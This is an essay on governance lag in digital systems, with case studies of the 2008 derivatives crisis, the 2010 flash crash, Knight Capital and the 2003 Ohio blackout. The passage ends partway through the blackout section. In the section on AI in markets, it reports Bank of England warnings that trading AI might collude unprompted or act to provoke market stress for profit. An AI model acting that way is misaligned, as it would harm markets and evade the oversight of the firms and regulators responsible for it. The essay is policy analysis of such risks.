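# Governance lag in digital systems as a source of catastrophic risk

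## What governance lag is and how to test its part in a disaster

Governance lag is the delay between a digital system creating a hazard and the responsible institutions recognising, regulating and policing it. Digital systems include trading venues, the software that runs a power grid, social networks, cloud services, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The responsible institutions are mostly public ones such as regulators, legislatures and courts, though in some industries standards bodies or operators' own safety staff share this responsibility. Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can write a sensible rule for a hazard that nobody has noticed. People disagree about how much the delay matters in a disaster. One view is that a technical fault causes the damage and slow institutions only let it go further. Another is that the delay is itself dangerous, because it lets hazards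 accumulate faster than anyone clears them.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The idea of governance lag predates computers. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that a society's material culture, such as its machines and factories, tends to change before the customs, laws and institutions that help people adapt to it. He called the interval cultural lag, and he tested the idea on workplace accidents. When most Americans farmed or used hand tools, serious injuries were few, and the common law of negligence, which let an injured worker sue whoever was at fault, was adequate. Machine industry made injuries common. By then judges had given employers strong defences, so a worker could lose his case if he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, or if he or a fellow worker had been careless. The remedy was workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost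 automatically. Ogburn estimated that the need for it arose between 1850 and 1870 but that it was not generally adopted until about 1915, a lag of about fifty years.

To gauge the harm done by the delay, Ogburn also projected the accident rates of the 1910s back onto census figures, and estimated that about 300,000 men died in American industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. He argued that earlier laws would have saved some of them, because employers who must pay for accidents work harder to prevent them. In a group of iron and steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as the laws were spreading. Ogburn conceded that other factors also reduced accidents, so the drop is only suggestive evidence that the laws worked.

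Legislatures and courts, not ignorance, held the Americans back for those fifty years. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, and several other European countries followed in the 1890s. But most American state legislatures met only every second year, courts struck down early acts in Maryland, Montana and New York, and the laws had to pass assemblies that represented everybody, while the injuries fell on one class.

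C. Wright Mills, a later sociologist, objected in 1959 that people who talk of lag present a judgement as a point about timing, because calling the law late implies a view of what the law ought to have been. The objection is fair. Ogburn himself struggled to fix the year in which his lag began, and a claim of lag without a starting date only expresses disapproval. A usable definition has to tie the beginning and end of a lag to datable events, and anyone who applies it has to defend openly whatever judgement remains.

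In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason why technologies get harder to control the longer regulators wait. While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms show, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is the Collingridge dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, the effects of a technology become evident only as it goes into products, spreads, grows in scale and settles into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change. Even prompt, competent officials would therefore face the dilemma, because the technology becomes harder to change while they wait for evidence.

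The modern version, called the pacing problem, is the idea that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to oversee it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) extends Ogburn's account with the claim that this difference in speed is growing, because legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades. The result is obsolete rules in some areas and no rules in others. One of Gary Marchant's examples is American air quality law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute orders the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. His evidence for the speed of technology comes from curves of computing power, gene sequencing, internet connections and patents. These measure performance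 and activity, and computing power can double without doubling the danger to anyone.

Genus and Stirling's reading of the Collingridge dilemma is more convincing than Adam Thierer's because it is based on the remedies Collingridge listed. Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) that the dilemma is just the pacing problem with an unstated recommendation to control technologies while they are young. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, build systems that tolerate error, and prefer many small units over a few huge ones, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. Such measures can reduce the harm a lag does without making the lag shorter.

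Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, suggest that some "governance deficit" is unavoidable, because institutions can judge a rule only after observing it in operation for a while. Their argument is conceptual and they offer no data. It seems right as far as it goes, and it makes zero lag the wrong standard for judging a regulator.

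### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Unlike these writers, the American sociologist Charles Perrow was chiefly concerned with sudden disasters. Starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the systems' own character, even if they happen once in a century.

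A system is liable to this when it is both complex and tightly coupled. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches others too quickly for anyone to step in. When a system has both properties, a small fault can become a cascade, a failure that spreads from part to part until the harm far exceeds the original fault. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where an oil rig on the water drilled into a salt mine underneath. The lake drained into the mine in seven hours, the canal linking it to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards and formed a 150-foot waterfall, and a gas well ruptured and caught fire, though nobody died. The operators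 of the rig and the mine had no understanding of how their operations were connected, and afterwards each party blamed the others.

Perrow's theory implies that oversight must come early, since no authority can intervene in a cascade that takes minutes or hours. But Perrow also held that ordinary precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. Princeton University Press's description of his book *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. A delay in making a rule may therefore do no harm if the rule would have added another such safeguard. Defenders of high-reliability theory, a rival school, are more hopeful about what disciplined organisations can achieve. Even Perrow thought that better organisation and technical fixes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, which gives regulators a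 useful goal.

Perrow mostly studied single plants, ships and aircraft. Researchers on systemic risk extend this concern to whole sectors. A systemic risk threatens the breakdown of an entire system rather than one of its parts, especially a system that society depends on, such as health care or energy. The standard description lists five features: consequences that cross borders and sectors, densely interconnected causes, effects that are out of proportion to their causes and have tipping points, a large role for chance, and policymaking that lags behind, at least partly because of how people perceive such risks.

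The description of a systemic disaster thus already includes delay, so anyone who collects such disasters will find a governance lag in every one. The lag's presence is no evidence that it caused the damage.

The International Risk Governance Center's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) give reasons why people underrate these risks. People intuitively look for causes that are close by in time and space. Trial and error misleads them when all goes well up to a tipping point and the mistake that crosses it is ruinous. Those who skimp on prevention benefit while others bear the consequences. Responsibility is divided among so many bodies that each answers for only a part and none has the legitimacy to act on the whole. This last reason bears most directly on governance lag, because it describes a hazard that everyone can see but no one has the job of removing.

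### The three parts of the lag

Splitting the delay into three parts makes it easier to date. Recognition lag runs from the first available evidence of a hazard to an authority acknowledging it. Rule lag runs from that acknowledgement to a binding rule in force. Enforcement lag runs from the rule in force to its application in practice.

Ogburn's example shows how the split works. If the toll of injuries was evident by 1870, and Alabama's 1885 statute, the first in the United States to soften employers' defences, counts as the acknowledgement, then recognition took fifteen years. The rule took about twenty-six more, since the first lasting state compensation laws came into force around 1911. Enforcement was unfinished when Ogburn wrote, because many of the laws were optional for employers and, by his estimate, most reached perhaps three-quarters of employees at best. Choosing another date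 of acknowledgement would shift years from one part to another but leave the total unchanged. The split is still useful because a remedy for one part may do nothing for the others. For example, better accident statistics would not have helped an act that a court had just struck down.

A hazard can exist in a system before there is any evidence of it. This blind period falls outside all three parts, and people keep joining the system during it, although no institution could have responded to the hazard.

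Liu (2026) divides the delay differently in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu worries more about their effect on work and market power than about accidents.

| Part of the lag | Begins with | Ends with | Nearest equivalent in Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | First available evidence | An authority's acknowledgement | Observational lag: the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible |
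| Rule lag | Acknowledgement | A binding rule in force | Institutional lag: the time from a verified signal to the start of a substantive response |
| Enforcement lag | A rule in force | Application in practice | No true equivalent; distributive lag, the time until support reaches affected workers or regions, comes at a similarly late stage |

Liu's institutional lag only loosely matches rule lag. Institutional lag can end when an agency opens a formal review, whereas rule lag lasts until a rule binds somebody. Public statements and preliminary consultations end neither. Liu counts coverage as well as speed, and this applies to any case, because an agency may react within weeks to the deployments it knows about while most deployments never appear in its reports.

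A statute's date can also be misleading. The European Union's AI Act dates from June 2024, but as Liu notes, after amendments in 2026 its core duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for certain AI in products that other EU legislation already covers. Rule lag continues during that wait because the duties can't yet be enforced.

Liu takes a middle position on whether lag is itself a danger. He calls it a "risk multiplier" that determines whether institutions catch other harms before they become entrenched. He presents this as a forward-looking argument and concedes that there is little direct data on deployment.

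### Exposure and risk

One can take the word "multiplier" literally. Suppose that the number of people who depend on a system doubles every D months, and that the lag lasts L months. By the time the rule arrives, the number of dependants has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If dependants double every 18 months and the rule takes six years, L/D is 72/18, or 4, and exposure is 2^4 = 16 times larger when the rule arrives. A system that began with 5 million dependants would then have 80 million.

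Because the exponents add, the growth factors for the parts of the lag multiply. If recognition takes three of the six years, the rule two and enforcement one, the growth factors are 4, about 2.52 and about 1.59, and their product is 16. Saving a year in any of the three parts reduces that product to about 10. The last eighteen months account for eight fifteenths, a little over half, of the person-years of exposure in the six years. The formula fits only the steep early part of a system's growth, since seven more doublings would take 80 million past the population of the world.

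Exposure counts the people a failure could reach, while risk also depends on how likely the failure is and how badly it hurts each of them. Engineers often make a system safer as they gain experience with it. If the yearly chance of harm to each person who depends on the system fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16,000 over the same six years in which exposure grew sixteenfold, the expected number of people harmed would be 5,000 a year at both the start and the end.

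Averages are a poor guide to catastrophe, though, because they don't show whether failures are coupled. If 80 million people use copies of a system that fail independently, each with a 1-in-16,000 chance of failing in a given year, about 5,000 people are affected every year, with little variation. If they all depend on one shared component with the same yearly chance of failing, the average is still 5,000 a year, but very probably nobody is affected for centuries, and then all 80 million lose the service on one day.

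### Two thresholds and five questions

The lower threshold for a catastrophe, called catastrophic loss, is more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars of damage. It comes from a 2026 Delphi study, which surveyed a panel of experts in repeated rounds. The upper threshold, global catastrophe, is the death of about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. An event can pass the lower threshold without killing anybody, and the damage figure is much easier to reach than the death figure because it works out to only 100,000 dollars per death.

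As more people come to depend on a system, a failure can reach the thresholds for catastrophe with less harm to each of them. With 5 million dependants, a failure would have to kill one in five to reach a million deaths, but with 80 million it would have to kill only one in eighty. The loss per dependant needed to reach 100 billion dollars falls from 20,000 dollars to 1,250. The same fault can therefore cause a merely bad failure at the start of the lag and a catastrophic one at the end. At either size, a failure would not be a global catastrophe unless the harm spread far beyond the people who depend on the system.

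Five questions test how much governance lag contributed to a particular disaster. What was the fault? Who knew, and when? Who could act, and how long did the rule take? Would timely oversight have helped? What stopped the harm from growing?

Investigators have to identify the fault first, because without one the institutions had nothing to respond to. Perrow's work affects where they should look. They tend to settle on the last person to make a mistake, such as someone who pressed the wrong key, but the fault may lie in how parts that each work properly interact. If so, a rule about training will not fix it, because the fault is in the design.

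To date the start of the lag, an investigator has to establish who knew of the danger and when. An engineer's memo or a run of user complaints may predate any regulator's knowledge by years, in which case the evidence existed but did not reach the regulator. If nobody could have known, the disaster falls in the blind period and does not show that anyone was slow to act.

The question of who could act is separate because a body that knows of a hazard often lacks the power to act on it. IRGC's point about scattered responsibility predicts such cases. The rule lag is the number of years from acknowledgement of the hazard to a rule, and the enforcement lag is the number of years from the rule to its application. Measuring these lags makes it possible to compare a power grid with a social network.

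The most important of the five questions is whether timely oversight would have helped. It is also the hardest to answer, because it concerns something that never happened. A fair test considers only rules that institutions could have written with what they could have known at the time and the powers they had or could plausibly have obtained. The question is then whether such a rule would have interrupted the events that led to the disaster. Sometimes it would not have, because operators were already ignoring an existing rule or because the extra safeguard would have added another possible point of failure. In such cases, the lag may have been irrelevant to the disaster, even if it was long and well documented.

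The last question is why the harm stopped growing. A circuit breaker may have tripped, an operator may have had a few minutes to act, or the fault may have already reached every machine it could. If an earlier rule had put the circuit breaker in place, governance was in time on that point, whatever else it missed. If luck stopped the harm, the recorded damage understates the danger, and the gap between the actual loss and the two thresholds is a poor guide to the next event.

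## Finance: unreported derivatives in 2008 and the flash crash of 2010

Financial regulators have larger staffs and firmer legal powers than most authorities that oversee digital systems, and a long history of panics to learn from. Governance still lagged in two American failures less than two years apart, for different reasons. Before the 2008 crisis, a law had kept regulators from collecting the records they needed. In May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, too fast for officials to step in, so only safeguards already built into the markets could help.

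### A market outside the regulators' reach

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's solvency. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, which record each trade and collect collateral from both sides. Banks negotiate others, called over-the-counter derivatives, privately. One kind, the credit default swap, works much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower or security defaults. Insurers have to hold reserves against claims, but American law did not require sellers of swaps to do so. If a big seller could not pay, all its buyers would lose their protection at once, and since nobody had a list of the buyers, lenders would have reason to distrust everyone.

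American authorities noticed this danger long before 2008. In May 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that the failure of one large dealer could spread to other firms and to federally insured banks. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, then chaired by Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the market needed stricter rules. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds, publicly objected the same day, and Congress soon barred the CFTC from acting for several months. The objectors had a serious legal argument. American law required futures to trade on an exchange, so a court that classed a swap as a future could declare it void. Even asking whether swaps were futures might cast doubt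 on contracts worth trillions of dollars.

In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which placed most over-the-counter derivatives between large, sophisticated parties outside the CFTC's authority. The act also barred the SEC from requiring reports on swaps, though the SEC could still pursue fraud. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from about 95 trillion dollars at the end of 2000 to about 673 trillion in June 2008, doubling about every 32 months on average. Face value greatly exaggerates what the parties stood to lose, but the cost of replacing all the contracts also rose more than sixfold.

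### AIG, Lehman and the missing records

A subsidiary of American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, had sold credit default swaps on about $78 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. The contracts obliged AIG to hand over cash as collateral if those securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs, a large buyer, asked for $1.8 billion in collateral. Two weeks later AIG executives told investors they could not foresee losing a dollar on the swaps.

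Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. AIG could not meet the new demands for collateral, and the next day the Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to 85 billion dollars. Public commitments later reached about 182 billion, which the government recovered with a profit. AIG's net loss for 2008, from all its businesses, was 99.3 billion dollars, just under the 100 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss. Losses from the wider crisis were many times that threshold.

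Lehman's bankruptcy exposed how little anybody knew about the market for credit default swaps. Traders guessed that sellers of protection against Lehman's default might owe as much as 400 billion dollars. When firms settled those swaps in October, only about 5.2 billion changed hands, because most firms had both bought and sold protection and their debts largely cancelled out. A central record would have shown this in advance. The guess had probably given firms another reason to hoard cash.

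It is less clear whether earlier reporting would have prevented much of the damage. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, and it treated the act of 2000 as a turning point. Peter Wallison, a member of the commission, dissented, arguing that AIG was an outlier and that the investigators had found no evidence that swaps passed losses from firm to firm.

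AIG's history partly supports both sides. The company had largely stopped insuring new securities backed by risky mortgages by early 2006, so a competent reader would have needed the reports by 2005 to prevent most of those sales. AIG also had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a savings bank. Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, told the Senate in 2009 that with hindsight it should have made AIG stop selling the swaps before December 2005. Some of AIG's other losses came from lending out its insurers' bonds and investing the cash in mortgage securities, which state insurance regulators oversaw. Reports would probably have shortened the panic after Lehman, but the supervisor closest to AIG failed mainly through poor judgement.

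The reporting rules came after the crisis. In September 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to central databases, and in July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act put this into American law. Firms began reporting most swaps under the CFTC's rules on the last day of 2012, more than fourteen years after Born's paper. The SEC regulated swaps on a single borrower or security, the kind that had ruined AIG, and firms began reporting those only in November 2021. In 2013, after the CFTC's rules had taken effect, commissioner Scott O'Malia said that his staff still could not find the "London Whale" in the new data. The press had given this name to a JPMorgan trader whose enormous positions cost the bank about 6 billion dollars in 2012.

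The derivatives crisis is only partly a digital case, and it shows much more about governance lag than about how software fails. Computer models priced the mortgage securities, and AIG relied on a model that estimated defaults but did not account for demands for collateral. But people negotiated the contracts, often by telephone, and confirmed them so slowly that in 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pressed fourteen large dealers to clear a backlog of paperwork. The losses unfolded over more than a year, and no program malfunctioned. The market lacked an electronic record that officials were entitled to read, although an industry body had already built a voluntary one for credit swaps in 2006.

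### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash was entirely digital. It started in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that trades only electronically and is based on an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes the E-mini as the contract through which prices form for the entire American stock market.

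The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch published an edited summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). By 2:30 p.m. in New York on May 6, worry about Greek government debt had pulled the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, down about 2.5%. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

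At 2:32 on 6 May, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge shares it owned. The agencies did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed. The firm used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

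The program sold a fixed share of trading volume, but volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were producing a great deal of volume by trading with one another, but they rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They first bought about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they exchanged over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. As volume rose, the program sold faster. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, trading per minute during the crash ran at nearly eight times its earlier level, which for a fixed share means selling nearly eight times as fast.

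Meanwhile, too few buyers intended to keep their contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors other than short-term intermediaries sold over 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. The program had by then sold 35,000, more than the difference. Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheaper futures and selling shares in the same index or funds that track it. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in fifteen seconds.

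At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the rally. It has an interest in that account, but the agencies also judged that the pause had worked. The selling program kept running until about 2:51 while prices rose quickly, so a large sale alone can't explain the crash. The program drove prices down when buyers had left the market.

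Shares had no common pause, and the disruption continued in the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop after a sudden fall. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were a data error, whether exchanges would cancel trades, or whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about, and many firms withdrew. Orders then met placeholder quotes, which firms post at extreme prices only to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars.

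Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60% away from those prices, and exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier price.

Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. This closely matches Perrow's warning that safeguards can create new kinds of accident. The crash also fits his account of tight coupling, since the fall spread from futures to shares within seconds.

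Officials and researchers have continued to argue over who was to blame. According to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, almost everyone suspected the high-frequency traders until the agencies reported. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price just ahead of slower participants. In 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on 6 May. He pleaded guilty the next year. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, found it unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

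The lasting damage was small and nowhere near catastrophic. Share indices ended the day about 3% down, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money. An exchange's own safeguard stopped the fall in futures, and the harm in shares ended largely because people had time to check that nothing else was wrong.

### Knight Capital and a rule already in force

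Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, lost about 460 million dollars in some 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. When the market opened, that server kept sending out orders for customer requests it had already filled. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system traded about 397 million shares. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which set off the old function there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

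The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, adopted it that November and put most of it into force in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to keep automatic controls that block orders beyond set limits before they reach an exchange. More than a year later, Knight Capital still lacked adequate controls. A working limit on the firm's total position would very probably have prevented most of its loss. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars in its first case under the rule. The delay that mattered was in enforcement, because nobody had checked whether one of the country's busiest brokers had complied.

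Knight survived for a few months on 400 million dollars from other financial firms and then agreed to merge with a rival. The failure did not spread further because the bad trades were Knight's own and it could pay for them.

### How long the remedies took

The agencies' staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after the flash crash (SEC, 2010). On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for the shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across all American markets for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the scheme to the larger Russell 1000 index. The SEC could move this fast because the exchanges already had the machinery to halt trading, the scheme was a trial, and it required no new law.

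The older market-wide circuit breakers did not trip on 6 May because they required a 10% fall in the Dow, which lost a little over 9% at its worst. After 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. From April 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 was enough to stop trading, and the index had fallen about 8.6% on the afternoon of the flash crash. These revised breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Pauses in single shares have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 pauses hit fewer than 500 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to value some of the funds.

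The consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order in American shares and options, took far longer. It is meant to let investigators reconstruct a day's trading without collecting incompatible records from each exchange. The SEC proposed it in May 2010 and ordered it in July 2012. It left the design to the exchanges, which compete with one another and had to agree on a joint plan, and approved that plan only in November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadlines and lost the contract in 2019. Brokers began to report in 2020, and the last main stage, which covered customers' identities, took effect in 2024. By 2025 the SEC had exempted firms from reporting customers' names and addresses on privacy grounds, and a federal appeals court had struck down the way the SEC divided the costs.

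| Remedy | Official acknowledgement | Rule in force | Application in practice | Probable effect on the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on private derivatives | May 1998 | December 2012 for most; November 2021 for swaps on a single borrower or security | Poor data in the first years | A shorter panic after Lehman; uncertain effect on AIG |
| Circuit breakers for single shares | May 2010 | June 2010, as a trial | At once | Would have prevented many of the absurd trades |
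| Market access rule | January 2010 | July 2011 | First penalty in October 2013 | Would have limited Knight's loss if Knight had complied |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | Ordered July 2012; brokers' duties from 2020 | 2024 | None on the day; a quicker diagnosis |

Twelve years is a poor performance, but the audit trail would not have stopped a crash. It doesn't cover futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini trades at the start of the flash crash. The CFTC had its own records of those trades, which Kirilenko and his co-authors used to identify the accounts behind each one. The audit trail therefore has the longest lag of any single project in the table but the weakest link to the harm, so ranking these cases by length of delay alone would be misleading.

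### The comparison with digital regulators

An OECD working paper of June 2026, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), uses this history to advise the regulators of today's digital economy. It identifies six challenges that digital regulation shares with finance: firms know more than their supervisors, authorities find it hard to recognise systemic risk, rules adapt slowly, the timing of intervention matters because practices become entrenched, rules may not work, and countries have to co-ordinate. Paech and Cohen find that fast-changing technology, opaque algorithms and business models that cut across sectors make these problems worse in the digital economy. Their main conclusion is that governments will have to commit resources on the scale of the reforms that followed 2008.

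The paper draws its lessons from eighteen case studies of the 2008 crisis and the rise of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). Case studies are useful for finding lessons, but these all come from finance, and because they were chosen around a known crisis, they can't show how often governance lag leads to disaster.

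Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that before 2008, lenders outside the banking rules had built up a sector of about 60 trillion dollars that regulators could barely see, so the first step is to require reporting in advance. The advice is sound, but the derivatives market complicates the diagnosis. Born asked to examine that market in 1998, and Congress took away her agency's power to do so. Firms knew more than officials partly because legislators had chosen that arrangement, and a bigger budget for supervisors would not have changed the statute.

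Paech also contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed in 2023, where authorities followed procedures they had prepared. The contrast is real, and the procedures helped to contain the failure, but supervisors had recorded problems at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them. The Federal Reserve found in its own review that 31 warnings from its examiners were still open when the bank failed. Depositors pulled 42 billion dollars out of the bank in one day, and the government had to decide over a weekend to protect deposits above the legal insurance limit.

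Paech stresses that the analogy with finance is limited. After 2008, financial supervisors at least agreed that they wanted stability. Regulators of digital services disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and no technical standard will settle those disagreements. He recommends binding co-operation where interests align and conditions on market access where they don't.

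Finance also has remedies that other sectors lack. Regulators can make a bank hold capital against losses, exchanges can cancel a bad trade the same evening, and a central bank can stop a run by lending, as the Federal Reserve did with AIG. No authority can undo a plane crash or lend electricity to a power grid, so a governance lag of the same length may do more damage outside finance.

### AI in the markets of 2026

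Financial supervisors again lack information, this time about AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. Forty percent of the firms described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of the authorities. More than half of the firms had adopted AI agents, though most of those firms were still running trials.

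Only 24% of the authorities that answered the question collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% did not and had no plans to start within two years. Just 5% tracked whether AI was making market prices move together, the issue most relevant to a crash, and 57% had no plans to start. Data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, a concern similar to the one about shared cloud services, was collected by 18%. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) highlighted how concentrated that dependence is, with 76% of the firms using OpenAI's models.

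The survey was voluntary and relied on self-assessment, and only two of the authorities came from North America, so it provides almost no evidence about the regulators responsible in 2008 and 2010. The comparison of adoption rates is also a weak measure of governance lag, because a supervisor doesn't need to trade as fast as a bank to oversee it, and the safeguard that halted the E-mini's fall was a simple automatic pause. The figures on missing data are more worrying because they describe a hazard at the recognition stage, where an authority can't tell whether it has a problem.

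In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading programs that learn their own strategies might amplify shocks, or collude without being told to. He wanted firms to test such programs thoroughly, keep them under tight risk limits and train them to respect the regulators' rules. In April 2025 the committee warned that an AI model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. It also worried that many firms relying on similar models could take the same positions and sell together.

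Both warnings concern future risks, and neither is based on a crash that AI agents have caused. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in late 2024, firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. Before the 2010 crash, an inspector could have read the settings of Waddell & Reed's program and seen that it ignored price, but a strategy that a model has learned may have no such setting to read. However, since 2018, rules in Britain and the European Union have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, whether they use AI models or older programs. Few of the authorities in the Cambridge survey could tell whether many firms would need to use it at the same time.

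## Electricity: the blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Iberia

Operators cannot pause a power grid the way an exchange can halt trading. Generators must match what customers use at every moment, and when a line or a power station drops out, the current shifts to other lines within a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent a blackout but did not know anything was wrong. On 28 April 2025, the Spanish grid collapsed in 33 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

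Grid operators watch frequency and voltage. Frequency, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when generators produce less than customers use. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors but does no useful work. Voltage falls where there is too little reactive power and rises where there is too much. If frequency or voltage strays too far, automatic relays disconnect lines and generators to protect them from damage. Each disconnection can put more strain on the remaining equipment, so the relays can spread a cascade. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any one component. After such a loss, North American operators have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one.

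### Ohio, 14 August 2003

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility that ran much of the grid in northern Ohio. The operators' screens still worked, so they assumed from the lack of alarms that nothing was wrong. The server running the software failed at 2:41 and its backup failed at 2:54. Technicians restarted the machines but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. General Electric, which had supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes try to change the same data at the same moment.

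Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees and shut down. Lines sag as they heat up, but one of these was carrying less than half its rated load. The company had let the trees grow too tall. Operators at a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm and did not follow up. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, lacked live data on an important line and also missed the trouble.

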